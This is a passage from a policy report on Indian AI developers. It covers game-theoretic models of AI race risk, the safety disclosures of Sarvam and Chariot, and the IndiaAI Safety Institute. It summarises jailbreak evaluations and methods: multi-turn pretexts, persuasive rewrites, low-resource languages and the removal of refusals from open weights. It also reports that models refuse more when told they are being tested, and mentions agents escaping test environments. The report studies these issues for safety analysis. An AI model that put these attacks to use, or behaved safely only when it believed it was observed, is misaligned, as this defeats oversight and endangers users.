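With µ = 1 and e = 1, this becomes 1 − 1/(n + 1), because n random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, and the leader's lead is one of those pieces. With two teams, the average lead is 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. Adding a third equal team reduces the average lead to 1/4 and raises the risk to 3/4.

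The third team's entry also leaves the existing teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model for firms, gives a team's expected payoff at e = 1 as the average safety level divided by the number of teams. When the third team joins, this payoff halves from 1/6 to 1/12, partly because each existing team wins less often and partly because winning has become more dangerous.

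An Indian entrant, however, would not draw its capability from the same range as the leading American developers. If the entrant's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5, while the existing teams still draw from 0 to 1, the same reasoning gives:

| Existing teams | Risk before entry | After a weaker entrant | After an equal entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 75.0% |
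| 5 | 83.3% | 83.6% | 85.7% |

Even the weaker entrant matters when there are two existing teams, because both may turn out to be weak, but it adds only 0.3 percentage points when there are five. The second row is closer to the situation in 2026, when several American and Chinese developers are ahead of any Indian one.

### When teams know less about each other

Teams may know only their own capabilities. A team with capability x then wins if every other team has less, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Slightly lower safety improves its chance of winning but makes a win more dangerous. These effects balance when e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is

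s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Capable teams take more precautions because they expect to win anyway.

If teams also don't know their own capability, they all choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and each unit of added probability is worth se to the team. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster if the team wins. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ equals 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

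The effect of a third team depends on the information the teams have and on µ, which measures how much ability counts relative to cutting corners. At µ = 4, differences in ability can be four times as large as the most a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

| What teams know | µ = 1, e = 1: two teams → three | µ = 4, e = 0.5: two teams → three |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% → 66.7% | 0% → 0% |
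| Only their own | 66.7% → 75% | 4.7% → 3.1% |
| Everyone's | 66.7% → 75% | 12.0% → 17.2% |

Adding teams lowers the risk in one case, when capabilities are private and µ is high. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Each extra team makes this less likely. Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception but still consider merging teams more useful in general.

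What AI developers know about each other falls somewhere between the private and public information cases. Anyone can test a released model and examine an open-weight one more closely, but developers know much more than their rivals about their own unreleased models. A high µ seems realistic for an Indian entrant and the leaders, because Sarvam could not make up a several-hundredfold gap in training compute by skipping safety tests. The gap between two leading American companies is much smaller, so a few weeks of testing might decide which releases first.

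### If the best team might lose

In the basic model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this rule with a chance of winning that depends on the difference in scores. They study two states developing a dangerous military technology. If the trailing state is behind by d, its chance of winning is

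1/(1 + eᵐᵈ)

where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state that trails by 0.6 wins about 35 per cent of the time at m = 1, 5 per cent at m = 5 and almost never at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the result of Armstrong and colleagues returns.

In a race with a trailing entrant, a lower m (a less decisive race) has two effects. The entrant, which may have taken fewer precautions, wins more often. But each state also gains less from cutting corners, so both become more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is usually larger, so a less decisive race is usually safer. They also find that public information is riskier than private information only when m is high, above about 6 in their main example.

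The missile race of the 1950s illustrates how beliefs about a rival matter. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States then built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. An entrant can therefore provoke a reaction by seeming more capable than it is, although publishing its model's weights makes it harder to exaggerate its abilities.

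The paper also considers a version in which the loser affects the risk of disaster, as it might if both states test the technology. Overall safety is then a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. Suppose the winner's level counts for three quarters and the loser's for one quarter. If the winner chooses 0.3 and the loser 0, overall safety is 0.225 instead of 0.3, even before either state changes its behaviour. In equilibrium, each state also takes fewer precautions because it gets less of the benefit from them. This version suits some AI risks better than the basic version, because an AI model well behind the best can still help someone carry out a cyberattack.

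Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between only two states, neither of which can choose to stay out. Their results therefore show how a trailing state behaves, but not what happens when a third state joins.

### If teams can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race with many rounds. Two states advance at random intervals through three levels of knowledge. In every round, each state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it understands, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. A state at the third level can deploy without any risk of disaster, which gives states a reason to wait that they lack in a single-round model.

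How catching up affects risk depends on how hostile the trailing state is and how useful its existing technology would be. If the state is only moderately hostile, or has little chance of winning with its existing technology, it waits, and catching up raises the risk. If it is very hostile and its technology is fairly effective, it gambles on that technology before the leader can finish. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the state can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

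An example from the draft shows how low enmity can prevent the gamble. Deploying the safer version carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, and an attempt with the weaker technology has a one in eight chance of ending the race, by victory or disaster. In the safest equilibrium, neither state deploys anything risky as long as enmity is at most 0.16. Above 0.16 the race becomes dangerous, at first mainly when neither state is ahead.

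Shared safety research can also make the race more dangerous. In another example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which neither deploys it. Research that reduced the risk from 21 to 15 per cent could therefore lead both states to deploy a technology they had been avoiding. Once both have deployed it, further safety improvements make the race safer.

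Stafford and colleagues extend the model to three states, comparing different arrangements of leaders and laggards, but they do not calculate the effect of adding a third state. One leader with two laggards is safest when enmity is low, while a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the weaker technology works well. They suspect, but do not show with the model, that more competitors would increase the risk if states could learn each other's secrets, because each would have less hope of reaching the safe version first.

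*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the danger from laggards. In a simplified form of its game, two players each choose always to be safe or always to be unsafe. Two safe players earn 59 each, but an unsafe player facing a safe one earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster. If the risk of disaster is below about 51.5 per cent, both players choose to be unsafe. Between that and about 92 per cent, they may settle on either behaviour, depending on what they expect of each other. Real companies have more options, and the experiment is better evidence of how falling behind affects people than of the size of any risk from AI.

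### Recent models of AI companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they race even though the expected value of winning is negative, because a rival's disaster would harm them anyway.

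The same paper also supports some kinds of entry, because a government-sponsored project that put safety before speed could lead private competitors to be more careful (UChicago Harris, 2026). An Indian developer with public support might have this effect, but only if it were committed to caution and its rivals believed that it was. Sarvam's stated aim, however, is to be competitive.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates the effect of each additional company in an illustrative scenario. Companies choose how much of their computing power to use for research that makes models more capable. Faster research improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. With two companies, each uses 11 per cent of its computing power for this research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53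 per cent. With three, the research share rises to 50 per cent and the probability of catastrophe to 75 per cent. With four, they reach 95 and 81 per cent. A fifth company changes neither figure because safety work takes the remaining 5 per cent of computing power, leaving no room for more research.

Gan chose the inputs so that three companies would produce the 75 per cent figure, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates of real risk. They also depend on the assumption that, at a given speed of research, the industry's total danger stays the same as companies join. If each company instead adds its own danger, research can slow as the number of companies rises beyond three, though total risk still increases in Gan's calculations. The model treats all companies as equally capable, so it applies to the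 leading case and has little bearing on a distant follower.

A trailing company might also affect the leader by changing the leader's profits. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the risk of disaster depends only on how advanced the most advanced firm is, so a second firm close behind adds no danger of its own. But a stronger rival can make further development more profitable for the leader, which then stops later. Once the danger is high enough, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar result for two equally advanced firms. Close competition does not always make them less cautious, because they pause when their technology is only a little beyond what they can make safe, though they race when it is far beyond.

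### What carries over to India

These models hardly apply to the present path, where Indian developers want a different prize. The follower case resembles the entrant at 0.4. Such a follower changes nothing in the basic model with public information. In the later models, it adds danger mainly if it can cause harm itself or is desperate enough to gamble.

Even the leading case might change little in the basic model. An Indian developer six months behind the best would probably also trail several other companies, and only the top two determine the winner's safety. The lead at the top is already small, and one more competitor matters less in a close race. For example, if the two best teams are at 1.00 and 0.98, the risk is 0.98 at e = 1, and an entrant at 0.9 does not change it. That number is an illustration, not a forecast. One more competitor also changes little in Gan's model, but there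 the reason is that research reaches its limit with four companies.

Of the model's assumptions, the single winner fits the present industry worst. Several companies sell good AI models at once, and the top position changes every few months. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, this looks like a low m, which weakens the reason to cut corners. That could change if AI systems began to speed up AI research so much that a small lead became permanent. An entrant close to the frontier would then be much more dangerous than today.

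Alliances matter because enmity can differ between pairs of teams. In the public version of the basic model, each trailing team's enmity towards the leader limits the leader's safety level. In the earlier example, the leader is at 1.0 and the trailing team is at 0.7, with e = 1. If a friendly entrant joins at 0.9 with e = 0.2, it will not try to overtake as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The hostile team still limits the leader's safety level to 0.3, so the risk remains 0.7. An Indian developer on good terms with the American leaders could therefore be much closer to them than a hostile one could, without making them less careful.

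Open weights could undo this advantage. If the friendly entrant publishes its model and the hostile team uses it to move from 0.7 to 0.9, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 0.9. In Gan's model, openness slows every company down, but only if they all publish all their findings about capabilities immediately, so that none can get ahead. An Indian company that released weights while its competitors kept their research secret would not produce that result.

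A minimum safety level can represent regulation in the basic model. Suppose the law requires s to be at least 0.5, again with e = 1. The team at 0.7 can then score at most 0.2, so the leader at 1.0 can choose s = 0.8 and still win. The risk falls from 0.7 to 0.2. If an entrant at 0.9 is under the same law, it can score at most 0.4, so the leader chooses s = 0.6 and the risk is 0.4. If the law doesn't cover the entrant, the leader still can't score more than 0.5, so the entrant wins by choosing s just under 0.4, and the risk is about 0.6. Covering the entrant therefore halves the risk it adds, from about 0.4 to 0.2.

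## What Indian developers do about safety

In the formal models, the danger from a new competitor depends partly on how careful it is. There is little public evidence about how careful Indian developers are, and most of it concerns Sarvam. The company trains its models to refuse harmful requests and has used automated attacks to look for weaknesses, but it has not published the results. Independent researchers have attacked its older models and reached very different conclusions.

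### What leading developers publish

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These policies mostly concern help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Each sets capability thresholds, and if a model crosses one, the developer is supposed to add protections, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security for its weights.

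Dangerous-capability tests show whether a model has crossed a threshold. A cyber test, for example, might give the model a simulated company network and measure how far it can break in. Adversarial tests, or red-teaming, check whether a user can get round the model's refusals. Developers need both because a capable model that refuses every direct request can still be dangerous if its refusals are easy to bypass.

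The leading developers usually publish the results in a model report, often called a system card, when they release a major model. Some also let outside bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test models before release. Incident reports, which describe failures during testing or use, are the newest of these practices and the least regular.

This standard is imperfect and has been falling. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the July index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that the largest companies had weakened important commitments while their models grew more powerful. The institute gave Anthropic its highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Comparing an Indian developer with the leaders can therefore show what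 evidence it has not provided, but matching them would not make it safe.

### What Sarvam and Chariot have disclosed

Sarvam AI's fullest account of its safety work is in the March 2026 release post for its two current models. The post describes training examples that cover both standard risks and risks specific to India. The work followed an internal specification of how the models should behave, modelled on the "constitutions" that some leading developers publish. Sarvam then used automated red-teaming to generate prompts that got past the models' refusals, and trained the models on safe answers to those prompts.

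All this is normal industry practice, and the attention to Indian risks may be better than that of foreign developers. But the post reports dozens of scores for mathematics, coding and other skills, and none for safety.

Sarvam first taught the models to refuse harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, successful tool use, following instructions and good formatting. The post mentions no reward for refusing harmful requests at this later stage. Sarvam also left out a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version during reinforcement learning. These choices can help a model learn new skills, but they could also weaken the refusals it learned earlier. Sarvam may have checked for this, but it has published no figures.

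The model card has the same gap, since Sarvam AI's list of its contents covers architecture, benchmarks and inference but not safety. When Sarvam moved its hosted service to the new weights in November, it told customers that the model's name stayed the same and that they didn't need to change any code. A hospital that had tested the old version for harmful medical advice would have started using the new one automatically, and the notice gives no safety results for it.

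| Practice | Sarvam's record up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Apparently none published; an internal model specification exists |
| Dangerous-capability tests | No published results; unknown whether Sarvam ran any |
| Adversarial tests | Done by automated red-teaming; results not published |
| Model reports | Published, with capability scores but no safety scores |
| Outside testing | Researchers have tested older models; no outside test before release is known |
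| Incident reports | Apparently none published; unknown whether there were incidents to report |

The uncertainty matters most for dangerous-capability tests. If Sarvam ran them privately and found little, its models may be safe to release, but if it ran none, it doesn't know whether they are. A foreign government can't tell which is the case, so a private test may reduce the risk without giving anyone else a reason to trust the models.

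Less information is available about Chariot. The official statement on Chariot-1, as IANS reported it, covers languages, efficiency and training speed but not safety tests. Launch statements often omit safety tests, and Chariot's model card has not been checked for this report. Faisal names the company's founders as Parth Sarthi and Suvrat Bhooshan. Bhooshan previously founded Gan AI, so Chariot is probably the successor to the Gan AI team that MeitY selected in 2025.

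Chariot's language models are so small that testing whether they can help with advanced cyberattacks would probably find little. Fraud is a more realistic concern, especially with a speech model that covers English and ten Indian languages, because telephone scammers could use a convincing voice.

The model cards, technical reports and policies of BharatGen, Gnani, Soket and Krutrim (an AI company started by the founder of the ride-hailing firm Ola) have not been checked either. Sarvam's record can't be used to infer theirs. BharatGen, for instance, is a university-led consortium and might publish safety results in academic papers.

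### The Seoul and New Delhi commitments

No Indian company has signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the main international pledge by AI developers. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the 16 original signers. Nvidia, the American startup Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The official list, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has not changed since then.

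Signers agreed to publish safety frameworks that explain how they assess the risks of their models and when they would not deploy one. An Indian developer could publish such a framework without signing. Signing also guarantees little, as Mistral and xAI both signed and failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment two years later.

Sarvam had an obvious reason not to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024, since it was nine months old and had no model near the frontier. But other developers behind the leaders were among the original signers, including Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Emirates. An Indian developer in the follower case would have plenty of precedents for signing.

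Four Indian developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced at its AI summit in February 2026. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts thirteen signers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* also lists Google and Microsoft, and names the Indian signers as Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket.

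The signers made two voluntary undertakings:

- They will analyse how people use their AI systems and publish anonymous, aggregated findings.
- They will strengthen the testing of their systems in underrepresented languages and cultural settings.

The purpose of the usage data is mainly economic. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the official aim of informing policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. Such data could also show how people misuse AI, but totals and averages tend to hide rare events, such as one user in ten million asking for help with a weapon.

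The commitment on languages is more closely connected to safety. Developers do most of their safety training in English, and earlier research found that people could get round GPT-4's refusals by translating requests into languages with little training data. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy, but note that it isn't binding. IANS reports in *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* that signers may also choose their own evaluation methods. A company could therefore meet the commitment by testing whether its model writes good Tamil, without testing whether it refuses dangerous requests in Tamil.

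The two New Delhi undertakings include no dangerous-capability tests, thresholds for withholding a model, protection of weights against theft, outside testing before release or incident reports, so Fortune (2026) was generous in calling them "safety commitments". The omissions matter more for the Indian signers than for most of the foreign ones, because Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket had not made the earlier Seoul commitments, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had.

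Singh and colleagues report that the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of testing resources for developing countries. The commons could make testing cheaper for Indian developers, but it would not require them to test.

### Inspect India Evals

Because Sarvam publishes its weights, researchers can test its models without its permission. The most detailed published tests cover Sarvam-M and Sarvam 1, which predate the current models.

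The most favourable result comes from *Inspect India Evals* (2026), which the IT ministry, MeitY, published in July. It presents six sets of tests built with the UK AI Security Institute's open testing software. One set measures resistance to jailbreaks over three turns of conversation, in which the attacker sets up a pretext, makes a harmful request and then presses for an answer. Another consists of direct harmful requests. A third tests whether a model answers ordinary questions about public digital services, such as the Aadhaar identity system and the UPI payment network, and refuses to help with fraud.

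The ministry tried the tests on compressed versions of five open-weight models:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts resisted | Direct harmful requests refused | Public-service requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M, 24 billion parameters | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
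| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The paper gives these results as percentages, so Sarvam-M appears to have resisted 80 per cent of jailbreak attempts. Five attempts are too few to estimate the true rate well. A model that resists half of all attempts would score at least four out of five about 19 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Sarvam-M's true rate runs from 28 to 99 per cent. The jailbreak tests cover seven languages, so five conversations can't include one in each.

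The paper acknowledges that the difference between Sarvam-M and DeepSeek-R1 on jailbreaks is not statistically significant (p = 0.524), and the ministry recommends at least 50 samples for each test. Only the difference on public services is significant (p = 0.048). That result is weak evidence because the paper compares the best and worst of five models and does not correct for making five such comparisons. A standard correction would require p < 0.01. The totals also do not show whether DeepSeek-R1 helped with fraud or refused ordinary questions.

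The scoring is another weakness. Simple rules score the clear answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is also one of the five under test, scores the rest. It got 26.2 per cent on a four-option exam in 16 languages, barely better than guessing, so it seems poorly suited to scoring answers in Telugu or Bengali. It also got all five of its English questions wrong, although Meta reports about 69 per cent for it on the original exam. If that rate applied here, the chance of five wrong answers would be about 0.3 per cent, which suggests a fault in the set-up or the scoring.

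Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. The set of direct requests has 50 prompts in each of five languages, English and four Indian languages, which would make 250, but the paper also gives the total as 200. Its summary gives Sarvam-M and Gemma 2 both 80 per cent on a combined "India Fairness Index", but its results give them 76.6 and 83.1 per cent. The index leaves out jailbreak resistance, while general knowledge makes up a quarter of it.

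The project's tests are still useful because they cover caste, Indian public services and local forms of fraud, which most foreign tests omit, and because anyone can rerun them with more samples. But the July results can't establish that Sarvam-M is safe, or safer than its rivals.

Any safety behavior in Sarvam-M may also come partly from Mistral, the French company whose model Sarvam built it on. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) identifies that model as Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which Mistral released both as a base model and as a version trained to follow instructions. Sarvam-M could have inherited some refusals if Sarvam started from the instruction-trained version, but Sarvam would have had to teach it most of them if it started from the base model. Researchers would need to run the same prompts on Mistral's models to find out whether the refusals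 were inherited. The result wouldn't apply to Sarvam-105B, which Sarvam trained from scratch.

### Larger tests

Sarvam-M did much worse in a far larger test. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) used 300 harmful questions, which GPT-5.1 rewrote in six persuasive styles, such as an appeal to logic or to authority. Translating the 1,800 results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi gave 7,200 prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how far they broke the tested model's usage policy, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

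On average, about 70 per cent of attacks on Sarvam-M succeeded, ranging from 57 to 79 per cent depending on the style. The model was weakest in Bengali, where 74.6 per cent succeeded. The average for Gemma 3 4B, which has a sixth as many parameters, was about 74 per cent, so Sarvam-M was no worse than some other open models. But a developer that specialises in Indian languages might have hoped to do clearly better.

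The difference from the ministry's result is probably not due to chance. If Sarvam-M resists 30 per cent of attacks, it would resist at least four out of five attacks about 3 per cent of the time. The tests also differ in their attacks, languages and judges. Mondal and colleagues include political lobbying and financial advice among their ten categories, so some of the successful attacks produced answers that broke a policy but were not especially dangerous. Their results are still the better guide to how Sarvam-M responds to persuasion, because they come from thousands of prompts and a stronger judge.

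They also found that good language skills can make a model less safe. Attacks on Nanda, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English, succeeded 68.3 per cent of the time in Hindi but only 23.2 per cent in Punjabi. The low figure probably reflects the model's poor Punjabi more than caution, since a muddled answer doesn't help an attacker. A model that gets better at an Indian language therefore needs safety training in that language.

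A Sarvam model scored even worse in an earlier test, but that score is harder to interpret. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models, including Sarvam 1 Base, with 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. In one part of the test, each model had to state in a fixed format whether it would comply, refuse or abstain. The jailbreak success rate in that part was 0.96 for Sarvam 1, 0.92 for Llama models and 0.51 for GPT-4o.

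Sarvam 1 used the required format correctly less than 20 per cent of the time, and the researchers counted badly formatted answers as abstentions. A success rate of 0.96 is hard to reconcile with this unless it applies only to the valid answers. A "base" model's failure to refuse is unsurprising, because it has only learned to continue text and developers normally teach refusal later.

The underlying tasks were also harmless. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri took ordinary Wikipedia passages and surrounded them with manipulative instructions. They counted a model as jailbroken if it carried out the task without refusing, even if its answer was harmless. The scores therefore measure how often models failed to refuse, not how often they gave dangerous help. When models could answer in free text, all 12 scored close to 1.0.

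More worryingly, Sarvam 1's answers to openly harmful requests contained a planted marker or unsafe vocabulary 39 per cent of the time, while most other models stayed at or below 2 per cent. Sarvam 1 is a base model and may only be repeating words from the prompt, but a company that built a product on it would need to add its own protections. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that training on Indian languages does not by itself make a model safer. One small base model is weak evidence for this, though the results for Sarvam-M suggest the same.

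Even a good score on a safety test may exaggerate how safe a model is in everyday use. Garg and colleagues gave Sarvam-M and three foreign models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. When they added a note saying that this was a formal safety test, refusals of harmful requests rose by an average of 13.8 percentage points (14.4 in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English). Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 3.9 points, so a general reluctance to answer does not explain the whole increase.

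This finding is a reason to check models in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* (2026), an opinion article, similarly argues for giving auditors full access before and after deployment. The finding doesn't prove that the models recognise tests on their own, because the note told them. They may also have read the note as an instruction to be careful.

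### Whether weaker models need fewer precautions

The obvious defence of Indian developers is that their models are too weak to need the precautions that leading developers take. The leaders' frameworks support this because they require stronger protections only above certain thresholds. Sarvam-105B did so badly at command-line work in the spring that it would be little use in an automated cyberattack. Stronger Chinese models are also free to download, so an attacker would gain nothing by choosing Sarvam's. Expensive tests could take money and engineers from a small company while barely reducing the risk.

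This argument is weaker for fraud, harassment and incitement, which don't require a frontier model. The comparison with Chinese models is also weaker in Indian languages, where Sarvam's models may be the best available. A scammer who wants thousands of convincing messages in Odia might have good reason to choose one. The jailbreak tests therefore matter on the present path, and Sarvam could run them cheaply.

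Indian developers can also build safety filters. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that checks prompts and answers for harmful content in English and ten Indian languages. The team trained it on two older graphics processors with less than 15 gigabytes of memory each. In one test of sensitive but harmless requests, it blocked none. A company can run such a filter on its own service, but a user who downloads a model's weights can leave the filter out and train the model to stop refusing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes this as a general weakness of open-weight models.

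Critics of the capability argument reply that developers need safety practices before they build a dangerous model. A developer can learn that its model has crossed a threshold only by testing it, and it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Model size isn't a reliable warning either, since Sarvam's November upgrade improved agent skills without adding parameters. Sarvam also wants its trillion-parameter model to compete in fields including cybersecurity and scientific research, both of which the leading developers' frameworks treat as possible sources of danger.

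Preparation also takes time. The Seoul signers had about nine months to publish their frameworks, while Sarvam gave itself six months to deliver its new model. A newcomer can move faster than the first companies did by copying published frameworks and using free testing software, as MeitY did. It would still need specialists in biology and cybersecurity, and someone with the authority to delay a release.

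The disagreement is partly about whether Indian developers will see danger coming. A developer well behind the leaders can learn from what happened when the leaders' models were at its level. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent. An Indian developer 18 months behind the frontier in December 2026 would be at roughly this level, so it would have good warning that its models may already need precautions.

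OpenAI has also shown what testing an open-weight model can involve. Before it released gpt-oss-120b, it trained a version to be as good as possible at biological and cyber misuse. It concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk, and published the results.

The capability argument seems right about the most expensive tests for Sarvam's current models and Chariot's. It does not justify publishing no results on ordinary misuse, and it probably fails for the trillion-parameter model if that model performs as Sarvam intends.

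In September 2026, after incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments, Indian experts Ravindran and Joshi called for independent checks and tiered rules on access to AI systems (*Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, 2026). Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) covered the wider debate on whether India needs binding oversight and independent testing.

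### What would be missing near the frontier

Sarvam would need more precautions in the follower case than it has disclosed so far, and many more in the leading case. A reasonable minimum, based on what the leading developers have done or promised, would be:

| Practice | Follower case | Leading case |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Cyber and biology tests before release, including on versions trained for misuse | Also tests for automating AI research and evading human control, repeated during training |
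| Safety framework | Conditions for withholding weights | Also conditions for delaying or stopping training |
| Protection of weights | Ordinary company security until release | Security against theft by states |
| Outside testing | Independent repetition of the main tests | Access before release and before wide use inside the company |
| Incident reports | Misuse and failures of the hosted service | Also failures during testing and internal use |

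In the follower case, the most important step a developer would skip is testing its model for dangerous capabilities before releasing the weights. If other companies have already released equally capable open models, the test might well show that one more adds little danger. But the developer would need to run the test to know this, especially if its model is better than the others in Indian languages.

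European law might require some of these practices, because Sarvam's planned model could exceed the EU's compute threshold for presumed systemic risk. If Sarvam offered such a model in Europe, it would have to run adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights for free would not exempt it. However, Sarvam could stay below the threshold by shortening the training run, and offer a fairly similar model without these duties.

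Safety would be harder for an Indian developer near the frontier because some of the danger arises before release. The developer would use its own models to write code and run experiments, so a model that evaded control could do damage inside the company. Its unreleased weights would also be a target for thieves, including foreign intelligence services. Sarvam currently has little reason to build strong defences against theft, because anyone can already download its main models.

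An Indian developer near the frontier also couldn't rely as much on other companies' experience. A developer 18 months behind can find out which tests earlier models failed and which protections worked, but one three months behind might reach a new capability before anyone had published a good test for it. Its own researchers would then need to design one.

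## The IndiaAI Safety Institute and the government's powers over developers

A developer's safety tests are more convincing if someone independent can repeat them. In India, repeating them would be the job of the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025. By October 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had 13 safety projects under way, but the government had not yet formally set up the institute. No Indian law requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

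### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests AI models for risks and develops methods for testing them. To be useful, it needs access to models, preferably before release and with their safeguards off, because refusals can hide what a model can do. It also needs staff who can test the models, and it has to publish enough of the results for others to rely on. Finally, its findings have to change what developers do, either because it can compel them to act or because they take its advice.

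The first AI safety institutes grew out of Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Until then, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), companies normally just briefed officials on the risks of their best models. At Bletchley they agreed to independent testing. Britain set up its institute to do some of that testing, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union followed with their own. Most of these bodies can only advise. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers under the AI Act.

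### From announcement to "formal constitution"

Indian discussion of an AI safety institute began in 2024. Chaudhuri (2024) talked to people in industry and government, then sketched what an institute might look like in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*. That December, ministers told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that they had consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute's scope and operating model.

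Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced the institute at the end of January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke design in which the IndiaAI Mission "incubates" a central hub, and universities, research bodies and companies join it by taking on projects. The research is supposed to use Indian data and suit the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity. The announcement did not mention a budget, staff numbers, legal powers or access to companies' models.

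The mission had already chosen eight projects, on removing learned information from models, synthetic data, bias, explainable AI, privacy, ethical certification, governance testing and algorithm auditing. Most went to public universities, including the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) at Jodhpur and Roorkee. In a second call, the mission sought work on watermarks, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. It picked five more projects from this call later in 2025: three on detecting deepfakes and forgeries, one on gender bias in farming models, and one on a tool for attacking language models to find their weaknesses.

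That makes 13, the same number Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, gave in October 2026, so the list seems not to have grown for about a year. The attack tool is the project closest to the tests leading developers run. Judging by their subjects, none of the 13 projects tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or evade human control.

Accounts of the institute's status conflict. In February 2026 PIB, the government's press office, listed it among the new institutions India was establishing. A month later the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work, and in September Business Standard reported that the government had established it. Yet on October 1 an opinion article in Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), treated India as still without one. Six days later Shrivastava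 said the mission would add projects after the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

These accounts are compatible if the institute is still a programme rather than an organisation. The mission funds research under its Safe and Trusted AI heading, and officials call this work the institute. The missing step could be giving the institute a legal form, a governing board, a director or all of these. No such step seems to have been announced by early December.

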